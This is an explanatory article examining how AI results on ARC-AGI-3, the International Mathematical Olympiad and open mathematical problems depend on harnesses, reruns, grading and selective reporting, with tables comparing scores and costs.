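ARC Prize replied that its official scores used a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to any customer of a developer's programming interface (API). He said that using different settings for different companies created "a potential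 parity issue", but that this was acceptable if testers reported settings and costs clearly.

That article's headline compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private ones, and this difference in games weakens the comparison. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public set was probably easier for it.

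### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize tested the effect of memory itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It ran the model on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with what it calls the Provider Adapter, which used OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

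| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

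At every effort level, the model scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter. This is much better evidence than OpenAI's July experiment because ARC Prize ran the tests on games the public had not seen.

With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort (bottom row) as with low effort, which is odd. Perhaps, without private reasoning, the model worked things out in its visible reply, which the harness kept. The Provider Adapter raised the score to 96.7% even at this setting, when there was presumably little private reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses probably accounts for much of that gain.

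With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That was the best of six results, but the choice hardly matters because the worst was 96.7%. Many news reports made a more serious error by comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that TNW's own coverage had done this. The improvement on the standard harness was still enormous, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

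### ARC Prize's rules, and the newest scores

ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately. Its *Official Testing Policy* also requires developers to agree not to retain data from the semi-private games. Testers turn off web search and code execution unless they state otherwise. They publish results and replays of the games within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already out. AI companies may donate money or computing power, but they get no control over testing or publication.

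Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two, such as 98.6% versus 99.9%, may be due to chance. The policy also caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness.

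ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary list, shows 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. The Fable score evidently doesn't come from the standard harness. If it comes from Anthropic's memory features, which company leads depends on the harness, with Anthropic ahead by about nine points on the standard one and OpenAI ahead by about two on the providers' own.

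The list has only one column for ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. It doesn't name the harness, so a reader could easily repeat the mistake that TNW corrected.

### Memory, code and methods made for the games

Retained reasoning and compaction are general memory features, not specific to puzzles. Code tools provide a second kind of help by letting a model write a program to read the board or search for a route. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote a maze solver, then added rules for combat and for guards that move. Engineers can provide a third kind of help by building a method for playing these games into the harness.

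*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harness, designed for unfamiliar environments. Schema has the model write a program that predicts the next board from the current board and a move. It checks the program against every move so far, and the model can use the program to search for a solution without using up real moves. Schema then plays the solution one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

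Without that last check, Claude Opus 4.8 played another 42 moves in one game after the board had contradicted its program, and ran out of energy. On the ten longest games, removing the check lowered the model's score from 72.9% to 52.4%.

GPT-5.6 Sol has played the 25 public games at maximum effort with all these kinds of help:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
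| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with notes and code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Different teams ran these tests, so the exact size of each step is uncertain. But the differences are far too large to dismiss as noise, and all the tests used the same model.

Code tools don't guarantee a good score. ARC Prize adapted a general agent called OpenClaw to the games and gave it memory and code execution, but it scored only 5.2% on the public set in May 2026. A weaker model may explain part of the low score.

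It can also be hard to distinguish general tools from a purpose-built method. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* attributes its score with Opus 5 to basic tools such as file search and a command line. But the published code takes its tools from PRO-LONG, whose creators had developed an earlier harness for ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize argues that purpose-built harnesses measure their designers' intelligence as well as the model's. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. The benefit was very uneven with a harness from Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. The evidence is more mixed, because the game with the 97.1% score wasn't among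 the three the researchers had worked on.

Schema also helps beyond ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won an average of 19.3 of 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 without it. At maximum effort the gap was much smaller, with 20.3 wins with Schema and 18.0 without it.

### Reruns and public games

Most of the outside scores near 100% come from the 25 public games, and the teams reported them themselves.

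| Harness | Model | Score on public games | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% | Weak games rerun with the stronger model; better score kept |
| Schema, September 2026 | Fable 5 | 99.2% | One model for all games |
| Strands Agents | Opus 5 | 99.95% | Not given |
| Tycho | Not given | 100.0% | Not given |
| Retrodict | Not given | 99.9% | Not given |
| baseline1 | Not given | 99.0% | Not given |

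The last three are from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists their costs as $2,986, $654 and $400. ARC Prize doesn't normally check these entries.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* discloses the rerun rule used to score Schema. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the higher score counted. The later paper's results for each game give an estimate of how much such a rule adds. In those results, Opus 4.8 averaged 86.1% by itself and scored below 80 on six games. Replacing those six scores with Fable 5's raises the average to 96.8%, a gain of almost 11 points.

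The combined figure would be badly misleading as a score for Opus 4.8, but it didn't misrepresent what Schema could do, because Fable 5 later reached 99.2% by itself.

Other teams avoid the problem by fixing the number of attempts. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), agents played each public game once per round of testing. They could restart a level after losing, but the restart counted as a move and lowered their score.

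A further weakness of the public games is that their solutions are available. To make this point, ARC Prize released a "harness" that only replays human games, and the community leaderboard lists it at 95.3%. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. That is an interesting result about models teaching each other, but it is weak evidence of how Gemini 3.7 Flash would handle a game that nobody had explained to it.

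It is unclear whether the public or semi-private games are harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them but 1.5% on the semi-private ones. According to the current testing policy, however, the public games are harder and semi-private scores should be higher. A score on one set therefore can't safely substitute for a score on the other.

The competition gives better evidence about purpose-built systems, because its entrants can't see the fully private games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, in results released on December 4, 2026. According to ARC Prize, an earlier Tufa entry that won a milestone prize used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. The winning systems had to run offline, so they couldn't use the largest commercial models. Their scores show that methods built for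 these games can work on unseen ones, though less well than the public results suggest.

### Which setup is fair?

A common minimal interface gives every model the same record and instructions, so a difference in scores can't come from one company's better summarizing software. ARC Prize also believes a future AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

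But the same interface can affect models differently, because a model keeps the reasoning it writes into its replies and loses any it does privately. OpenAI had trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, as it is in ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI can therefore reasonably object that the standard harness tests a setup its main products don't use. Some people do use such a setup, though. The same post advises developers to move off OpenAI's older interface and mentions other evaluators whose harnesses dropped the reasoning.

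ARC Prize's aim of treating people and machines alike also supports letting models use memory features, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. But the testers could not run code, so the same aim supports leaving code tools out of the main comparison.

When a test uses each provider's features, nobody can fully separate the model from the software around it, because the retained reasoning is hidden from ARC Prize and companies summarize long conversations in different ways. This could easily account for a two-point gap in scores but matters little for a gap of 60 points.

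Each setup is suited to a different question:

| Setup | Question its score answers |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, semi-private games | How well does the model learn a new game if it must write down what it wants to remember? |
| Provider Adapter, semi-private games | How well does it learn with the memory features its developer offers? |
| General coding tool | How well do the model and its programs do together? |
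| Purpose-built harness, public games | What can the model and its engineers achieve on games the engineers could study? |
| Competition entry, fully private games | How well does a purpose-built offline system handle games its builders haven't seen? |

### Practice on similar games

None of these setups can rule out that a developer trained the model on thousands of similar games, even if the test games were held out. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, and it nearly quadrupled the previous record on the standard harness. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Ning's view that this pattern is consistent with training on similar games.

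Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, answered that the weak result on one game could be an isolated setback and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Neither argument shows how much of the gain was general, because Anthropic hasn't explained what caused it.

There is better evidence of a general improvement in GPT-6 Astra. MazeBench, a large three-dimensional puzzle world, came out in July 2026, three months after the model's training data ended. Without tools, Astra collected 14% of the gems and visited 103 of 256 rooms. The next-best model, Fable 5.1, collected 2% and visited 12 rooms. One of MazeBench's two designers had also worked on ARC-AGI-3, so the two benchmarks may have something in common, but Astra's lead is very large.

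A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean a model can learn any job. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra had reached human-level general intelligence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

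### The o3 preview of December 2024

ARC Prize had faced a similar problem with ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series. Its tasks show a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks when it generated 6 answers per task and stayed within a $10,000 limit. A second configuration generated 1,024 answers per task, used 172 times as much compute, and scored 87.5%.

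OpenAI had trained the preview on the benchmark's public training tasks. This was legitimate, since those tasks exist for that purpose and the test tasks were different. But it meant that the system had practiced this kind of puzzle before it was scored, and in one case it ran at a cost few customers would pay.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Both the model and the amount of computing had changed, so it's unclear from the drop how much each had contributed to the preview's score. The preview's result was no longer exceptional by November 2026, when the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

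## The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, whereas ARC Prize designs its games to test AI. AI companies have no say in the IMO's problems. Each country sends a team of six. On each of two days, the students have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. They have to write proofs, and a complete proof earns 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

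In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems. Both models scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had announced a silver-level score of 28. The three scores are not directly comparable because the companies obtained them under different conditions.

### What the companies disclosed

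The 2024 score came from two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain that experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then ran for two to three days, while students have nine hours in all. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and former IMO gold medalist, still called the result "great work". The extra time and translation made proofs easier to find but couldn't make a wrong proof pass Lean's check.

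In 2025 Google used a version of its Gemini Deep Think model that read the official problems and wrote ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's researchers described theirs as a general reasoning model not built for the IMO.

| Condition | Google, 2024 | Google, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Experts' translation | Official text | Official text |
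| Time | Two to three days | Within the students' limit | Within the students' limit |
| Help | Formal proof language | Collection of solved mathematics problems; general tips on IMO problems | No tools or internet |
| Parallel attempts | Not stated | Yes, number not stated | Not stated |
| Amount of computing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The two 2025 results also differed in who graded them. At the IMO, graders called coordinators agree on each student's marks with the leader of the student's team. The coordinators use a marking scheme written before the exam, according to vEnhance, the blog of American team coach Evan Chen. Google said that coordinators had graded its model's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI didn't enter the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). It had three former IMO medalists grade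 each proof, and finalized the scores only when all three agreed.

Accounts differ on how official Google's grading was. The Express Tribune reported that 2025 was the first year in which the IMO coordinated officially with AI developers. But in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the graders recalled company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Those coordinators had no team leaders to argue with and no meetings to keep their marks consistent. The same grader wrote that there had been no formal rules for AI participation, and that companies could keep a poor result quiet, whereas students' marks are published even if they score zero.

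The dispute matters less because both companies posted their proofs for anyone to check. It is much less certain how the models produced them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Google acknowledged in its announcement that the IMO had confirmed its answers but not its system or process.

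### Tao's altered exams

Just after the contest, Tao argued on the social network Mastodon that people shouldn't think of AI's ability as a single quantity. What a system can do may vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on its resources, the help it gets and how its developers report the results. To illustrate, he imagined changing the exam for a team of human students. Most of his changes have some counterpart in the AI results.

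| Tao's change to the students' exam | Nearest counterpart in the AI results |
|---|---|
| Several days per problem, or a machine that fits months of work into one session | Days of computing in 2024; an unknown amount within the time limit in 2025 |
| The team leader rewrites the problems in an easier form | Experts' translation in 2024 |
| Textbooks, calculators, proof software and the internet | Lean in 2024; Google's collection of solutions in 2025 |
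| All six students work together and share dead ends | Google's parallel exploration of solutions |
| The leader suggests approaches and steers students away from bad ones | Google's general tips, although no human is known to have stepped in |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Any selection among a model's own drafts |
| The leader withdraws the team silently if it does badly | Any company that tried the exam and announced nothing |

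Tao concluded that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of the altered ones. A calculation shows that this is plausible. Suppose each student has a one-in-three chance of solving any problem. A student working alone has less than a 2% chance of solving at least five, which would earn gold. If six students work independently and their leader always recognizes a correct proof, the best-of-n formula gives the team a 91% chance on each problem. The team's chance of solving at least five is also about 91%, even though no student has become better at mathematics.

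Tao added that his warning was not about any single result, and that he wouldn't comment on self-reported scores unless the companies had disclosed their methods before the competition. This rule is strict, but it addresses both silent withdrawals and hidden help.

The comparison with students has limits because a computer can run many lines of reasoning at once in ordinary use, and forbidding this would understate what customers can get. Who chooses the final answer matters more. Joseph Myers made this distinction before the exam, in a late June message in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). He wrote that a model could make many attempts if the model itself selected which ones the graders should read, but that people shouldn't pick the best of 100. He also wanted the graders to be coordinators who had marked the students' work on the same problems.

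Tao's changes would not turn most teenagers into gold medalists, since a student who has no idea how to prove a statement gains little from six attempts. Likewise, the help each company gave its model comes nowhere near accounting for five correct proofs. Tao's argument is strongest against close comparisons, such as ranking Google's 35 points against OpenAI's or calling either model equal to a student with the same score.

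### Five manageable problems and a very hard one

Even if both companies had followed identical rules, the exam would have revealed little about progress, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Its argument rests on a scale on which Evan Chen rates olympiad problems by difficulty. These are his ratings for 2025, with Epoch AI's view of each problem:

| Problem | Field | Rating | What it demands of a person |
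|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Working through many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 only one was hard. Chen rated it 50, a rating given to just two other IMO problems since 2000. Both models solved every problem rated 25 or below and failed to solve the one rated 50.

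AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, though with translated problems and more time. The 2025 exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

A result is informative only if models of different ability would be likely to get different results. In 2025, a model that can solve problems rated up to 30 and one that can solve problems rated up to 45 would both have scored 35. On an exam with problems rated 5, 10, 20, 25, 35 and 40, the weaker model would score 28 and the stronger one 42. The 2025 exam didn't separate the best students well either. The most common score among them was 35, which 46 students got.

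The exam's organizers wrote new problems for human contestants, not to showcase AI, which protected against contamination and against developers choosing easy tasks. But six problems can easily leave gaps in the range of difficulty, which a larger test can help fill. Google later tested the gold-medal model on a harder collection of olympiad-style proofs. Human graders gave it 65.7%, compared with 23.3% for the best model from outside the Gemini family, though Google had built the test itself.

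Before the competition, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that some results might cause excitement without revealing anything new, and pointed out that the baseline was already high.

The argument's weak point is that Chen's scale measures difficulty for people. Problem 1 is about covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can notice that one line must run along a side of the triangle, remove it, and be left with a smaller version of the same problem. The models reached this conclusion through paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. Problem 3, rated the hardest of the five, can be solved by substituting prime numbers into the given condition, a kind of step that language models had long handled well. Solving the "easiest" problem may therefore have been the larger advance for a language model. Epoch AI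 noticed the oddity but guessed that the new models had only needed more time to find an algebraic way around the spatial step.

Epoch AI did think the exam showed something about reliability. Each company submitted one proof per problem, and none of the five had logical gaps. Computers can't automatically check proofs written in ordinary language, so the models, or the systems around them, had to judge whether their proofs were sound. OpenAI's Wei also said its model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6, and it didn't submit one. Being able to judge its own work would also make a model more useful in other fields where experts can recognize good work but software can't.

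Five correct proofs out of five give a lower bound of only about 55% on the success rate for problems like these, by the formula for unbroken runs. The two companies' results support each other, but a company whose model had made mistakes might not have announced its score.

### Publicly available models on the same problems

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new mathematics competitions before the problems can enter their training data. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports how six models did on the 2025 IMO. Each model wrote 32 proofs of a problem, then picked one by judging them in pairs in a knockout tournament. It did this four times for each of the six problems, writing 768 proofs to produce 24 answers. Two people independently graded every answer without knowing which model had written it.

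The average scores were well below gold:

| Problem | Chen's rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
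| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total out of 42 | | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The cutoff for a bronze medal was 19 points. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the exam, came closest to it. Its 24 answers cost about $200.

These results support the doubt about Chen's scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5 points on problem 3 but only 1 on problem 1, and no model made progress on the geometry problem, which he rated as easier than problem 3. The experimental models were therefore a bigger improvement on other language models than his ratings suggest.

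Selecting among 32 proofs made a large difference. One of the graders looked through some of the unselected proofs, found many very weak, and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection. The estimate was an impression from a brief look, but even 10% would be only 4 points. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compared such methods to students working separately and then pooling their answers. In MathArena's case the model itself chose the proof, so the method meets Myers's condition.

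*Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported that the model solved five of the six problems when run through a series of steps with carefully written prompts. That would be worth 35 points, compared with 13.3 in MathArena's tests. But the prompts included hints, such as a suggestion to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem, so these hints were closer than Google's general tips to the help from Tao's team leader. Nobody had independently verified the result when Epoch AI discussed it in August 2025, but it still suggests that much of the ability behind the gold-level scores was already present in a model anyone could use.

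### Perfect scores in 2026

The next IMO took place in Shanghai in July 2026. Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, and so did several AI systems.

Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a test version of a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42. Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. According to The Standard, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and the companies had to submit their answers within a time limit. RedNote said that its test rules forbade human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded its model's proofs.

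Other perfect scores came from tests outside the competition:

| System | Who ran the test | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Three AI models; human experts for one proof per problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cline, a maker of coding software | Two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Four models, including Kimi K3 | Deedy Das, an investor | Not stated |

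Anthropic described its conditions in the most detail. Claude Opus 5 had no tools or harness, and wrote four independent proofs for each problem. Three AI judges accepted all 24 proofs. Two of the judges were Anthropic's own models, but human experts also gave full marks to the first proof for each problem. Anthropic had specified in advance which proofs the experts would grade, so nobody could pick out the best ones.

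This is better evidence of reliability than either company provided in 2025, because it includes repeated attempts and rules out selection among finished proofs. When an attempt used up its 256,000 tokens, Anthropic ran it again with less reasoning effort. One of the 24 proofs came from such a rerun, so a strict count would be 23 successes in 24 first attempts. All 24 proofs concern the same six problems, so they show more about consistency on this exam than about performance on olympiad problems in general.

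Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a cheaper test. Its AI graders didn't know which model had written each proof and could compare the proofs with reference solutions. Other groups also got a score of 42 from GPT-5.6 Sol with different harness settings, so the score is less likely to be due to one team's setup or lenient grading.

Cline's title also shows why a medal is a poor unit of measurement. The cutoff for gold depends on how the students do, and it fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026. A score of 30 would have earned a model gold in 2026 but not in 2025.

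So many systems now score 42 that the IMO can no longer rank the best ones. The 2025 exam had no problems at the difficulty where they probably differed, and the 2026 exam had none hard enough. Harder olympiad problems might separate them, but wouldn't necessarily measure the ability to do research. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

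## Open mathematical problems announced as solved

Unlike a problem set at the IMO, an open problem has no known solution, and often nobody knows whether the statement is true. During 2026, AI systems resolved many open problems, some of them famous. A valid proof remains valid even if it was produced under favorable conditions, which distinguishes these results from a robot film or a benchmark score.

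### What a checked proof settles

If a proof passes Lean's check, the theorem is proved, even if the system needed a thousand attempts, a million dollars or a hint from a specialist. For this reason, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats AI solutions as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics.

A Lean check covers only the statement written in Lean, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Translating a long proof into Lean used to take experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the same job took 30 hours.

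A checked proof doesn't show how often the system succeeds, how much each success costs, how much people helped, or whether to expect similar results on other problems.

### Tao's objections, and one more

Terence Tao took up these gaps in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, the subject of the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He observed that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarize his four objections:

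- Companies announce successes but not failures, so there is a numerator without a denominator.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost of computing.
- Skilled mathematicians may have steered the system, and the prompts are usually unpublished.
- Part of a solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically tried different models on the same problems. Without such a comparison, it's unclear which models could have found a given proof, or when AI first became able to find it.

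An OpenAI announcement of August 1, 2026 illustrates the first two objections. An internal version of its Astra model had produced ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Understanding AI reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown had mentioned failures, including attempts at the Millennium Prize problems, and guessed a success rate of at most 1% to 5%. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the rate 2%.

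A rumor is weak evidence, but this one illustrates how much the cost per solution depends on the number of problems attempted. If OpenAI spent up to $2,000 on each of 500 problems, the ten solutions cost up to $100,000 apiece. OpenAI had also calculated its figure at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra's eventual prices were about twice as high.

### A literature search taken for a solution

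Overlap with earlier literature caused an embarrassing mistake in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician, left behind many hundreds of these problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website.

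Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. TechCrunch reported that Weil deleted the post.

GPT-5's literature search was still useful. Old solutions can be hard to find when they appear in obscure journals or use different terms, and a mathematician might waste months on a problem that somebody solved in the 1970s. But Weil's post claimed that GPT-5 had solved problems, and the results only supported a claim that it could find existing solutions.

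Even without AI, a list's labels can mislead readers about when a problem was solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier. A developer that picks problems from such a list therefore has to search the literature before calling a result new, and its own model may be the best tool for that search.

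Overlap with earlier work also varies in degree. At one extreme, a model repeats a published proof. At the other, it combines known techniques in a way no one had tried, which is how mathematicians often work. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. Experts may need months after an announcement to decide how new the argument is.

### OpenAI's 372 results from about 4,000 problems

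OpenAI partly answered Tao on October 6, 2026, when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to report how many problems it had attempted and how much computing it had used. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

The success rate depends on what counts as a success. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that the 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" their problems. Leech and colleagues give the shares that were full solutions (63%), solutions of special cases (27%) and results with a complete Lean proof (42%). Dividing by 4,000 gives these rates:

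| What counts as a success | Results | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or substantial progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

All four rates describe the same release. The last, the share with formal proofs, partly reflects how far OpenAI had got in translating its proofs, since the company said it would add more. Quanta Magazine puts that share lower, at about a third.

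Some of the proofs had errors. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 more within a day. These are a small fraction of the proofs, and published mathematics contains errors too. When the startup Axiom Math formalized a huge theorem about finite groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. More of OpenAI's unformalized proofs could be wrong, but more than a hundred would have to fail to halve the number of full solutions.

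The set of problems matters as much as the definition. Leech and colleagues contrast the new rate with one of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A drop from 45% to 9% doesn't have to mean that the model got worse. Suppose a model solves 45% of an easier group of problems and 5% of a harder one. If 11% of the problems it receives are from the easier group, its overall rate will be

0.11 × 45% + 0.89 × 5% ≈ 9.4%.

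To estimate the model's chances on a new problem, a mathematician needs to know which group the problem resembles, and can't learn that from either overall rate.

The 372 include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 entries on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models ranked by comparing problems in pairs. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the rate on these problems was 18%, about twice the overall rate. This is moderate evidence that the 372 are not mostly minor problems nobody had bothered with. It is not stronger because ProofAtlas describes its ranking as a model-based assessment and not an expert consensus. The list also gives an idea of how much room there is for partial success, since 243 of the 500 problems in the October 6 edition were open with some special cases already solved.

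### What a result cost, and how much people helped

OpenAI reported that the average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of its chatbot. That average covers only successful attempts. If failed attempts used as much computing, a customer working through a similar list would need about 32 hours (4,000/372 × 3) for each result and 51 hours for each full solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost between $100 and $1,000, so each result would cost around $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take.

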